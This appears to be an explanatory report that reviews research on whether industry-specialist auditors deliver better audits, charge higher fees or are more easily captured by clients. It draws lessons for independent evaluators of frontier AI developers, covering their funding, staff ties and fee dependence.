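The matched comparison found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small one. The measured difference in averages was about 0.1 points in the specialists' favor, and the spread of the matched data implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.24 points. That rules out anything like the original gap of 1.7 points, but it doesn't comfortably rule out a benefit of 0.26 points, the low end of what Minutti-Meza's full-sample regressions had found. He did check whether matching had left him with too little data, and the effect on accruals still appeared in random samples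 of the same size drawn without matching. For going-concern opinions the sample size did matter, so that result is weaker. He also found no benefit in industries with volatile earnings, high accruals or fierce competition, where expertise might matter most.

The version of the paper published in 2013 adds client fixed effects, which compare each company with itself in other years. Suppose a supermarket chain keeps one auditor for ten years, and the auditor becomes the industry leader in year six. The test compares the quality of the chain's accounts before year six with their quality from year six onward. Any lasting feature of the chain, such as an honest finance director, is present in both periods, so it can't explain a change between them. Minutti-Meza reports that this test supported the matched results, as did a test using a different measure meant to capture an auditor's industry knowledge.

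Companies normally choose when to change auditors, and a company may hire a better one because it has already decided to clean up its accounts. Arthur Andersen's clients, however, had to switch in 2002, when the firm, one of the five largest in accounting, collapsed after prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice. Minutti-Meza studied 393 of these clients. Some moved from a specialist to a non-specialist, some moved the other way, and the rest saw no change. He found no sign that accounts improved at companies that gained a specialist compared with those that lost one. He also found no sign of a benefit from specialists when he compared 287 of the clients with 287 similar companies that had kept their auditors.

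This test has three weaknesses. Some of Andersen's staff joined their clients' new audit firms and kept auditing the same clients, so a company could change firms and keep most of the same auditors. Every auditor may also have become more cautious in 2002, after the scandals of that period. Finally, Minutti-Meza compared only 2001 with 2002, and a new auditor may need more than a year to change a client's habits.

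In one test, Minutti-Meza randomly assigned each company in his sample to one of five imaginary audit firms. He labeled the leading firm in each industry a specialist and ran the usual regression. He repeated this procedure 1,000 times.

The imaginary specialists appeared to do better in 97.4% of the runs. On average, their clients' discretionary accruals were 0.25 points lower, almost the same as the 0.26 points at the lower end of his results for real auditors. The imaginary firms had no expertise and did no auditing. A firm became a "specialist" when it was randomly assigned an industry's largest companies, which had low accruals anyway.

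Minutti-Meza points out a flaw in this test too. All the companies had real auditors, and the larger companies were more likely to have real specialists. If those specialists did improve the accounts, the improvement would still be in the data and would be attributed to the large companies' imaginary auditors. The simulation therefore shows that the standard method produces an effect when the label "specialist" is meaningless, but not that real specialists have no effect. The matched pairs are better evidence on that because they compare real specialists with real non-specialists.

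Minutti-Meza concludes that market share is an unreliable guide to audit quality, not that industry knowledge is useless. A firm with a small share of an industry's listed companies can still learn about the industry by auditing private companies, advising businesses, training staff or hiring people who have worked in it. His results are therefore compatible with the planted-error experiments, in which researchers selected auditors for their experience rather than the size of their clients.

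### Do specialist partners do better in difficult audits?

An audit firm with thousands of employees may lead the market in retail and still send someone who has never audited a supermarket. Data on the partner in charge of each audit should measure expertise more closely. Until recently, American companies didn't have to disclose that partner's name, but the regulator that inspects auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), collected the names.

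Aobdia and colleagues used these confidential records for the four largest accounting firms, covering 8,097 company-years from 2008 to 2013. They measured a partner's expertise by the partner's share of all audit fees in the client's industry the previous year. They checked whether the company later restated its accounts (10.7% did), whether it reported a suspiciously small profit, and how large its accruals were. For 502 audits, they also knew whether PCAOB inspectors had found serious faults in the auditor's work. This helps because the inspectors examined the audit itself rather than only the resulting accounts.

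In this 2016 draft, Aobdia and colleagues found no link between a partner's specialization and any of the four measures. The result held when they matched similar clients and when they measured specialization by the share of the partner's own work in the industry rather than by market share. Audits led by specialists did take more hours. The researchers suspected that some of the extra work was unnecessary and that clients couldn't tell.

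They also suggested reasons why a partner's knowledge might not show up in the results. Partners worked an average of 301 of the 7,538 hours spent on an audit, or 4%. The rest of the team follows the firm's standard methods, and a firm might give a partner who is new to an industry a team that knows it well. If so, comparing partners would miss expertise elsewhere in the team.

The published version, *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* (Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli, 2021), separated simple audits from difficult ones and reached a different conclusion. Companies with specialist partners were less likely to restate their accounts, but only if the audit was difficult. The paper starts from a model in which less qualified experts are just as good with clients' simple problems but worse with difficult ones.

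An average over all audits can hide a benefit limited to difficult ones. Suppose a fifth of audits are difficult, and specialists cut the chance of a restatement in those from 20% to 15%. In the rest, the chance is 8% whether or not the partner is a specialist. The overall rate is then 10.4% without specialists and 9.4% with them. If half of a sample of 8,097 company-years had specialist partners, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 points. A researcher could easily miss the 1-point gap, even though a quarter fewer restatements would matter a lot to companies with difficult audits.

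I would not put too much weight on one such result.

The draft found nothing in the full sample, and splitting a sample gives researchers a second chance to find something. But the split follows from the model and agrees with the experiments, where industry knowledge helped most with errors that take understanding to find.

### When clients do not want a thorough audit

Kowaleski (2022), in *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, studied American broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. The law requires annual audits, but many privately owned broker-dealers have little reason to want a good one. Their managers can choose the auditor themselves and keep everything except the balance sheet out of public view.

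Broker-dealers also give researchers an unusually direct measure of what an auditor achieves. Most researchers see only the final accounts and have to guess what the auditor changed, but broker-dealers must send regulators unaudited figures within 17 business days of the end of the year and audited ones normally within 60 days. Kowaleski compared the two sets of figures for net capital, a measure of the safe and easily sold assets a broker has to fall back on. He counted a difference of at least 5% as an audit adjustment, meaning a material correction made during the audit.

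A broker with sloppy bookkeeping gives any auditor more to correct, so Kowaleski looked at brokers that had just changed audit firms and controlled for whether they had needed a correction the year before. He had partner data for 568 of these changes. The predicted chance of a correction was 15.2% with a partner who audited 16 brokers and 20.7% with one who audited three. The evidence suggests that the specialists made fewer corrections because they missed errors. They spent fewer hours on each audit, and Kowaleski found no sign that they used those hours better.

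This result came from specialist partners at small audit firms. At large firms, specialists did not do significantly better or worse than their colleagues. Kowaleski's explanation is that brokers who want a cheap, undemanding audit seek out partners who provide one, and those partners end up with many clients. Regulators had banned several partners with many broker clients for inadequate audits, but the result was the same when he excluded those partners.

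Brokers are an extreme case, and listed companies usually have stronger reasons to want a good audit. But the study shows a general problem with market share as a measure of expertise. Clients choose an auditor partly for what it knows and partly for other qualities, which may include leaving them alone, and researchers can't separate these reasons by counting clients.

Kowaleski's data also show that counting restatements can miss many accounting errors. He estimated that firms auditing only private companies left material errors in about 5.5% more of their broker clients' accounts than firms that also audit listed companies, but only 1.2% of those clients restated. Most of the errors apparently stayed in the accounts, and a researcher counting restatements would have recorded those audits as successful.

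### Two answers from the same Spanish companies

Spain has long required the lead partner to sign the audit report, so researchers can identify the partner without confidential data. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch studied about 100 listed companies from 2005 to 2013 and measured partners' specialization separately by industry rank, number of clients and market share. None of the three measures had a significant effect on discretionary accruals or on how often the partner gave an unfavorable or qualified opinion.

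Two years later, García-Blandón, Argilés-Bosch and Ravenda (2020), in *Learning by Doing?*, studied the same market and years using a different measure. They counted the audit reports each partner had signed since 1995 and grouped them by how closely the earlier clients resembled the current one. For a partner auditing a builder, for example, they separately counted reports on other builders, on other companies in the same broad sector, and on companies in unrelated sectors.

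Discretionary accruals were lower when the audit partner had audited more companies in the client's own narrow subsector (one of 28). Experience in the rest of the broad sector, experience in other sectors, and years spent with the same client made no significant difference. Being the current market leader didn't help either. Partners with subsector experience were also more willing to give going-concern warnings, but the effect was not significant when the researchers combined all kinds of unfavorable opinion.

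The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A measure based on market share in a single year would count a new partner with two clients in one small industry as a specialist, and would leave out what a partner of 20 years' standing had learned from former clients. A record of past audits is closer to what people normally mean by experience.

Still, the positive result depends on few cases, at most a quarter of the 798 company-years in the sample. In the rest, the partner had signed no earlier report for another company in the subsector. Partners may also have gained experience with private companies, which the registers don't cover.

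Evidence from other countries is just as uneven. In Taiwan, Chi and Chin (2011) found that specialist partners gave more unfavorable opinions, but the effect on discretionary accruals was only marginally significant. In China, Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) found no significant effect on opinions.

The relevant experience may sometimes be narrower than an industry. Hoitash, an accounting professor at Northeastern University, describes two recent studies in which auditors with expertise in a particular type of complex transactions and accounts did better audits. An auditor who understands complicated financial contracts could use that knowledge at an airline as well as at a bank.

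### How much of the effect survives?

The evidence that specialists do better is weakest for whole audit firms, although most of the favorable studies examined them. When researchers compare similar clients, a national market leader's advantage in discretionary accruals is probably no more than about 0.3% of the client's assets, and it could be zero. City offices look no better. Minutti-Meza defined a city specialist as an office with over 30% of the local market and found that, among matched clients, those of specialists had discretionary accruals about 0.4 points higher than the others.

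The case for specialization by individual partners is stronger, but it depends on how specialization is measured. Relevant past audits seem to be a better guide than current market share. The benefit is most plausible where the audit is difficult, though nobody has a reliable figure for its size. The American finding on restatements and the Spanish finding on experience both need repeating in other data, and the study of brokers suggests that a long client list can be a bad sign.

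None of these studies shows how well an auditor with no knowledge of an industry would do. Aobdia and colleagues found that partners who described themselves as specialists in the client's industry led about 90% of the American audits for which the researchers had this information. The large firms rarely assign a complete outsider, so the studies have mostly compared auditors who know an industry well with auditors who know it somewhat better. Even if the difference between those two groups is small, both could do much better than a novice.

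## Do specialist auditors charge more?

Many studies have found that specialist auditors charge more than others for a similar audit. In two well-known Australian studies, the difference averaged 34% and 24%. But as with audit quality, the difference is hard to find when researchers compare similar clients, and in some industries specialists seem to charge less.

Accounting researchers call the extra amount that specialist auditors charge a fee premium. A client deciding whether to pay it needs to know if it buys a better audit or if the specialist can charge more because no other local firm knows the client's industry.

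### How researchers measure the premium

Comparing average fees would be misleading, because specialists tend to have large clients, and large clients take longer to audit. Researchers therefore use a regression to predict what each company would pay an ordinary auditor. A simple version is

ln(fee) = a + b₁ × ln(assets) + b₂ × (complexity) + b₃ × (risk) + b₄ × (specialist) + ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. Complexity might be the number of subsidiaries, and risk might be whether the company lost money last year. The specialist variable is 1 if the auditor is a specialist and 0 if not, and ε is whatever part of the fee the other terms don't explain.

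Logarithms suit the analysis of audit fees because the factors that affect fees tend to change them by a percentage. Fees rise roughly with the square root of the client's assets, so a company four times as large pays about twice as much. A specialist's premium is also more likely to be a percentage of the fee than a fixed sum.

Suppose b₄ is 0.17. The specialist premium is then exp(0.17) − 1, or about 18.5%, so a specialist would charge about $185,000 extra on an audit that would otherwise cost $1 million. The percentage premium is close to the coefficient when the coefficient is small, but the gap widens as the coefficient grows. For example, a 34% premium corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.29.

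The estimate's accuracy depends on which other variables the researcher controls for. If specialists' clients more often want their audits finished quickly, and the researcher has no data on deadlines, the extra charge for fast work will look like a specialist premium.

### Who pays a premium?

*Auditor brand name reputations and industry specializations* (Craswell, Francis and Taylor, 1995) estimated audit fees for 1,484 listed Australian companies. It compared specialists with non-specialists within the Big 8, the eight largest accounting firms at the time, to rule out the effect of a famous name. The specialists charged 34% more on average.

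Later studies suggest that the premium depends partly on the local office. In Australia, Ferguson, Francis and Stokes (2003) found an average premium of 24% for auditors that led the client's industry in the client's city and ranked in the top two nationally. The top two national firms earned no premium in cities where another firm led. In the United States, Francis, Reichelt and Wang (2005) linked premiums to auditors that were specialists both nationally and in the city. *Big 4 Audit Fee Premiums for National and City Specific Industry Leadership*, which covers the United Kingdom from 2004 to 2011, reports a premium only for firms that led at both levels.

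This pattern makes sense if expertise belongs to particular people, since an Adelaide winery gains little from a wine expert in its auditor's Sydney office. But it would also appear if expertise made no difference and the leading office had no serious local competitor.

Studies disagree about which clients pay more for specialists. *Auditor Industry Specialization, Client Bargaining Power, and Audit Pricing* (Casterella, Francis and colleagues, 2004) found an American premium only in the smaller half of its sample, among companies with assets below $123 million. The obvious explanation is that large clients can bargain down fees by threatening to leave. *Note on audit fee premiums to client size and industry specialization* (Carson and Fargher, 2007) found nearly the reverse in Australia, where the premium was concentrated among the largest clients in each industry. Carson and Fargher suggest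 that large clients ask for additional audit services, in which case part of the premium pays for extra work.

Client size may have distorted the Australian result, as it did the early studies of audit quality. If the regression underestimates what an industry's largest companies pay any auditor, specialist or not, the difference will look like a specialist premium among those companies. Minutti-Meza compared fees for matched clients and found no consistent evidence of a premium.

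*Auditor Industry Specialization and Evidence of Cost Efficiencies in Homogenous Industries* (Bills, Jeter and Stein, 2015) found that specialists charged less in industries where companies' operations are alike. An auditor can reuse more of its work there. Suppose an audit firm needs 400 hours to design good tests of how banks estimate their bad loans. At $200 an hour, the design work costs $80,000. If the firm can use the same tests at ten similar banks, that comes to $8,000 per bank.

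### Better work, market power or reused knowledge?

These findings point to three explanations. Specialists may do better work, which costs more to produce or is worth more to the client. They may have market power because clients have too few alternatives to bargain. Or they may save money by reusing knowledge, which lowers the fee if they pass the savings on. Minutti-Meza notes that because four firms audit most listed American companies, specialization could leave one firm dominant in an industry, with high fees and poor audits.

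The fee alone can't distinguish these explanations, but each predicts a different combination of fees, hours and errors.

| Explanation | Total fee | Hours worked | Fee per hour | Errors left in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better work | Higher | More, or the same hours from more expert staff | Same or higher | Fewer |
| Market power | Higher | Same | Higher | Same |
| Reused knowledge, savings passed on | Lower | Fewer | Same | Same |
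| Reused knowledge, savings kept | Same | Fewer | Higher | Same |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and their effects on the fee can cancel out. Suppose an ordinary auditor needs 5,000 hours and charges $200 an hour, for a fee of $1 million. A specialist needs 15% fewer hours but charges $235 an hour, for a fee of $998,750. A researcher comparing the two fees would find no premium, even though the specialist works more efficiently and charges more per hour.

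The existing evidence doesn't fit any of the rows neatly. A whole firm's market leadership seems to improve the accounts little or not at all, so it's hard to attribute a premium of 24% or 34% mainly to better work. American audits led by specialist partners took more hours, although reusing knowledge should reduce hours. The specialist partners who audited brokers did spend fewer hours, but they also missed errors. It's impossible to tell from fee data alone whether an audit was efficient or skimped.

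Moon and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, separated two reasons for an unusually high fee. For example, an audit firm might generally charge 10% more than the regression predicts, and charge one client another 15% on top. Premiums that an auditor charged across its clients were associated with better audits, but the study found no such link for premiums specific to one engagement. This supports the idea that some expensive auditors are worth the money, but the result did not simply reflect industry expertise, so it is only weak evidence about specialists in particular.

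To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need data on fees, hours and an independent count of errors for the same audits. An event that changes only one of the possible causes would also help, such as a second specialist office opening in a city. If the first office then cut its fees while its hours and its clients' errors stayed the same, market power was probably behind the premium. If knowledge reuse explains the premium, a specialist's hours per audit should fall as it takes on more clients that are similar to each other.

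### Rivals that refuse to share an auditor

In 1989 two accounting firms merged to form Ernst & Young, which soon had to give up PepsiCo as a client, apparently because Coca-Cola, another client, asked it to. Auditors see costs, contracts and plans that a client's competitors could use, and a specialist by definition works for several competitors.

Aobdia studied this problem in a doctoral dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*. An "information spillover" occurs when something an auditor learns from one client reaches another. Aobdia looked at mergers between large audit firms, which left some rivals sharing an auditor without having chosen to, and at the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced many companies to choose a new auditor. Rivals were reluctant to share one. The reluctance was clearer among secretive manufacturers and in industries where a few companies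 dominate but can easily move into each other's business.

In later work, Aobdia looked at large tariff cuts, which expose an industry to more competition and so make a leak more damaging. After the cuts, the share of rival pairs with the same auditor fell by about 2 percentage points in the affected industries, relative to other industries. The average share was 19%, so this is a fall of about a tenth.

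The fear seems to have some basis. In the dissertation, companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising than companies with different auditors. Similar companies might choose the same auditor, but Aobdia used Andersen's collapse to test this and concluded that sharing an auditor caused at least part of the similarity. Tian, Yan and Zuo found that companies sharing a local audit office cite each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs do. Patents are public, so this doesn't show that auditors reveal secrets. An auditor may help a client notice which published inventions matter to it.

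Fear of leaks can limit specialization in a small market. If an industry has four big companies and none will share an auditor, each hires a different firm, and no firm learns how all four work. The same fear may also raise fees, because a company that rules out its rivals' auditors has fewer firms to bargain with. Aobdia found some evidence that auditors charge more to clients who worry about leaks.

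Audit firms can reduce the problem by assigning different partners to rival companies. Kang, Lennox and Pandey, in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that concern about leaks makes rivals less likely to share a partner but doesn't stop them from sharing an office. But the evidence is better for specialization that comes from a partner's own experience with similar companies. The paper's results suggest that when companies aren't worried about leaks, sharing a partner can lower fees and reduce misstatements, so rivals that insist on separate partners may be giving up both benefits.

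An evaluator that works only for leading AI developers has very few possible clients, and nearly all of them compete with one another. Technology can protect some of their secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, a nonprofit institute led by Miles Brundage, tested a Google model inside a secure computing environment. The setup was designed to keep Google from seeing AVERI's questions and AVERI from seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Such a setup helps less with a governance audit, because the auditor has to read confidential records and will remember them when it visits the next developer.

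### What do AI evaluations cost?

There seem to be no public figures for what dangerous-capability tests or frontier AI audits cost, including what the six companies that promised to hire auditors by 31 December will pay them. Without data on fees and hours, nobody can estimate whether specialist AI evaluators charge more. Even a full list of fees would be hard to interpret, because some of the best-known evaluators don't charge developers.

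METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it significant free access to their models. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work, out of about $38 million for a joint project with the research organization RAND. That money supports research as well as evaluations, so dividing it by the number of models tested would not give a meaningful price per model. Free evaluations are still not cheap to produce. Barnes, who founded METR, points out that it has to compete with AI companies for staff.

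AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. The Decoder reported that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. METR is stricter and turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

The pilot gives a rough idea of the costs. The secure environment added less than 5% to the computing required, and the larger expense was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. An evaluator that has done this work with one developer should find it easier with the next. Specialists in accounting can make the same kind of saving when their clients are alike.

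Other evaluators do charge, including FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges commercial developers market rates where practical, partly to avoid subsidizing them. It doesn't publish the rates. It also limits income from these developers to 10% of its total revenue, so it cannot expand just because they want more evaluations. Every $1 million it earns from them requires at least $9 million from elsewhere.

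OpenAI pays outside testers in money or subsidized computing, whatever the results, according to a summary of *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) by the marketing company Stan Ventures. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not the prices. It also lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known benchmark, accepts donations from AI companies and names its donors.

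Donations may not cover regular audits of every large developer. Once developers pay for most of the work, price competition could become a problem. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor warns that firms that audit properly risk being undercut by those that don't. The auditor has a commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real when a developer can keep its promise to be audited by hiring either kind of firm. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested two alternatives. The industry could pay into a common fund, or each developer could pay for its own audit but not choose the auditor.

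## Are specialist auditors more easily captured by the companies they check?

An auditor is captured when its judgment drifts towards the interests or outlook of the companies it audits. Auditors that serve a single industry are more exposed to capture in some ways, because they have fewer possible clients and their staff have fewer possible employers. Auditors that specialize in one type of risk, such as biology, may be no more exposed than generalists, since they can find work in many industries. However, there is little direct evidence that specialists are more lenient. The best evidence on biased auditing, a randomized trial in India, suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays them.

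### How can a client capture its auditor?

Fees are the most familiar way for companies to gain influence over their auditors. An auditor that gets a fifth of its income from one client has a strong financial reason not to annoy that client. Specializing by industry makes this worse when the industry is small. A firm that audits only supermarkets in a country with four chains depends on all of them, while one that audits only restaurants has thousands of possible clients and can afford to lose one.

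Hope of future work or access can influence an auditor even if the client pays nothing today. An accounting firm might want a consulting contract, and an AI evaluator might want access to the next model. Access can matter more than money to a donation-funded evaluator, which has little to show donors without it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, a set of independence rules from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum, cannot deal with this pressure. A biosecurity laboratory that falls out with one developer can go back to working for drug makers, while a group that tests only leading AI models has perhaps half a dozen other developers to work with.

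A third route to capture is staff moving between auditor and client. Auditors who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to criticize it, and those who have just left one may be reluctant to fault their own past work. Specialists are more exposed because their skills are worth most to the companies they check. Someone who is good at detecting deception by AI models has few likely employers outside AI, and developers can usually pay more than nonprofits.

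The evidence from accounting is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unexplained accruals at companies where a former partner of the audit firm had become an executive or director. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no sign of worse accounts at companies that had hired finance executives from their auditor.

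According to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's disclosures, one of the people who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The question on AEF-1's checklist is only whether evaluators *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so METR could correctly answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Such periods are harder to apply in a narrow field. If only 30 people can run a certain test well, and 20 of them have worked for a developer in the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period would leave 10.

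An auditor can also come to see things as the client does without being influenced by money or the prospect of a job. A specialist who has seen the same doubtful practice at ten companies may start to think it is normal. But a generalist who has never seen the practice may have to rely on the client's explanation of it. Specialization could therefore increase or reduce this kind of capture.

AI evaluators and developers sometimes also share friends and offices. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with catastrophic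 risks from AI. That outlook could lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger as easily as to excuse a developer, so the resulting bias is not necessarily capture.

### Do specialists have more reputation to lose?

The main argument that specialists are *harder* to capture is that a scandal would cost them more. Suppose an auditor can keep a $1 million client only by overlooking a problem, and will lose the client anyway if the truth comes out. A specialist known for its work in that industry might also lose ten other clients of the same size. Overlooking the problem then pays only if the chance of exposure is below one in eleven. A generalist whose other clients are in unrelated industries might lose only two of them, so overlooking the problem would pay if the chance were below one in three.

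This assumes that exposure is reasonably likely and that clients want an honest auditor. If they don't, a reputation for leniency attracts business. The best evidence for this is Kowaleski's finding that, at small audit firms, partners with many broker clients apparently missed more errors.

Some evidence also favors specialists. Lim and Tan (2008) studied clients that bought other services from their auditors, which ought to make an auditor more reluctant to upset them. As spending on these services rose, specialists became more willing than other auditors to warn that a client might not survive. Specialists may have been protecting their reputations, or the extra work may have taught them more about the client. More generally, Reynolds and Francis (2001) found that offices of the largest accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with clients that supplied more of the office's income.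 This may be because a big client's collapse can do more damage to an auditor.

It is less clear how much an auditor's disgrace hurts its other clients. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that shares in Arthur Andersen's other clients fell after the firm admitted destroying documents about the energy company Enron. But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) attributed much of the fall to other news, including a drop in energy prices that hurt the many energy companies Andersen's Houston office audited.

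### What do Enron and the 2023 bank failures prove?

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after it admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million over four years. Andersen had audited it since the mid-1980s, and all four routes to capture were open. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussing whether to keep Enron as a client thought its fees might reach $100 million a year. Several of Enron's finance executives had come from Andersen, and Andersen staff worked at Enron's headquarters year-round. One of Andersen's accounting experts had objected to some of Enron's methods, and in March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

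Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Desai warns of the same problem in AI, where a firm might help a developer design its safety controls and then assess them.

Andersen was one of the leading auditors of energy companies, which makes it a specialist by accounting's usual definition, although it also had clients in nearly every other industry. Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. However, Francis (2004), in *What Do We Know About Audit Quality?*, puts Enron at more than a third of the Houston office's income from listed clients. The auditors who had to stand up to Enron therefore depended on it far more than Andersen as a whole did.

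Andersen audited about 2,300 listed American companies, and well under 1% of them collapsed in famous accounting scandals, as Enron and the telephone company WorldCom did. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) found that Andersen's large clients did not restate their accounts significantly more often than large clients of its main rivals. Other energy traders are a closer comparison to Enron. Dynegy and CMS Energy, both Andersen clients, later restated their accounts, but so did Reliant, which Deloitte audited.

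The Enron case shows that a specialist with a huge reputation to lose can still give in to a client. It can't show that specialists do so more often than generalists, since people chose to study Enron because its audit failed.

The 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic are weaker evidence. KPMG had audited all three, and had approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. First Republic's chief executive was a former KPMG partner, and Signature's chief risk officer had led KPMG's audit of the bank.

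KPMG specialized in banks. Its clients included Citigroup and Wells Fargo, which had combined assets of about $4.3 trillion at the end of 2022. The three failed banks had about $0.53 trillion. The surviving banks held 89% of these five clients' assets, and including KPMG's other surviving bank clients would raise the share.

It still looks suspicious that KPMG audited all three banks, but less so because their failures weren't independent. The banks had similar weaknesses, particularly large uninsured deposits, and the first collapse frightened depositors at the others. If the failures had been independent and KPMG had audited a third of comparable banks (an invented figure), the chance that it audited all three would have been (1/3)³, or about 4%.

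A company can also fail when its accounts are correct. Silicon Valley Bank had lost about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they were repaid, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules allowed it to value these bonds at roughly what they had cost, and a note in the audited accounts disclosed the loss. Critics can reasonably argue that KPMG should have warned that the bank might not survive. But the failure doesn't establish that the accounts were misstated, let alone that KPMG overlooked something to please a client. Similarly, an AI evaluator could correctly report that a developer had followed its safety policy even if the policy was too weak to prevent a disaster.

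### What happens when the client no longer chooses the auditor?

Cases like Enron don't show whether the auditor would have behaved differently under other arrangements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

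The existing rules contained several safeguards. Every audit team needed qualifications in environmental engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

The system still worked badly. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were apparently not taking them.

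The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying. This covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
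- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The auditors knew about the rechecks but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

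Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | Old system | New system |
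|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still made false reports, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system, where someone other than the plant paid them. Differences in expertise can't explain this, and neither can better auditors choosing to join the new system, because the same firms did both sets of audits.

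About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average reduction, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

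The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

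The trial didn't compare specialists with generalists, so it leaves open whether specialists are easier to capture. It does show that technical qualifications and limits on how long an auditor keeps a client can fail to prevent capture when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

The result may not fully carry over to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. The Gujarat regulator also had real power, and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Finally, the researchers could draw on dozens of audit firms. If only two laboratories can run a certain biology test, assigning one at random changes little, and only its rival can recheck its work.

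### How many clients would an independent AI auditor need?

Accountants have rules against depending too much on one client. Under the profession's international ethics code, if a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, another accountant has to review the audit. Under British rules, a firm must give up a listed client that regularly supplies more than 10% of its fees. These limits don't apply to AI evaluators, but they give some idea of how much dependence other fields accept.

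If an auditor's only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, and all of them paid the same amount, each would supply 16.7% of the auditor's income, which is over both limits.

| Number of equal clients | Share of income from each | Below 15%? | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | No | No |
| 7 | 14.3% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 10.0% | Yes | No |
| 11 | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |

The auditor would need seven clients paying equal fees for each to supply less than 15% of its income, and eleven for each to supply less than 10%. There may not be eleven developers for it to audit. Unequal fees make the problem worse. If one of the six companies paid twice as much as each of the others, it would supply 28.6% of the auditor's income.

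If an auditor with the same six equal clients earned 10% of its income outside AI, each client's share would fall to the 15% limit. Reaching the 10% limit would take 40%. A biosecurity laboratory or a large accounting firm could do this easily. The limits are therefore a problem for auditors that work only for AI developers, and this has little to do with whether they specialize in one type of risk.

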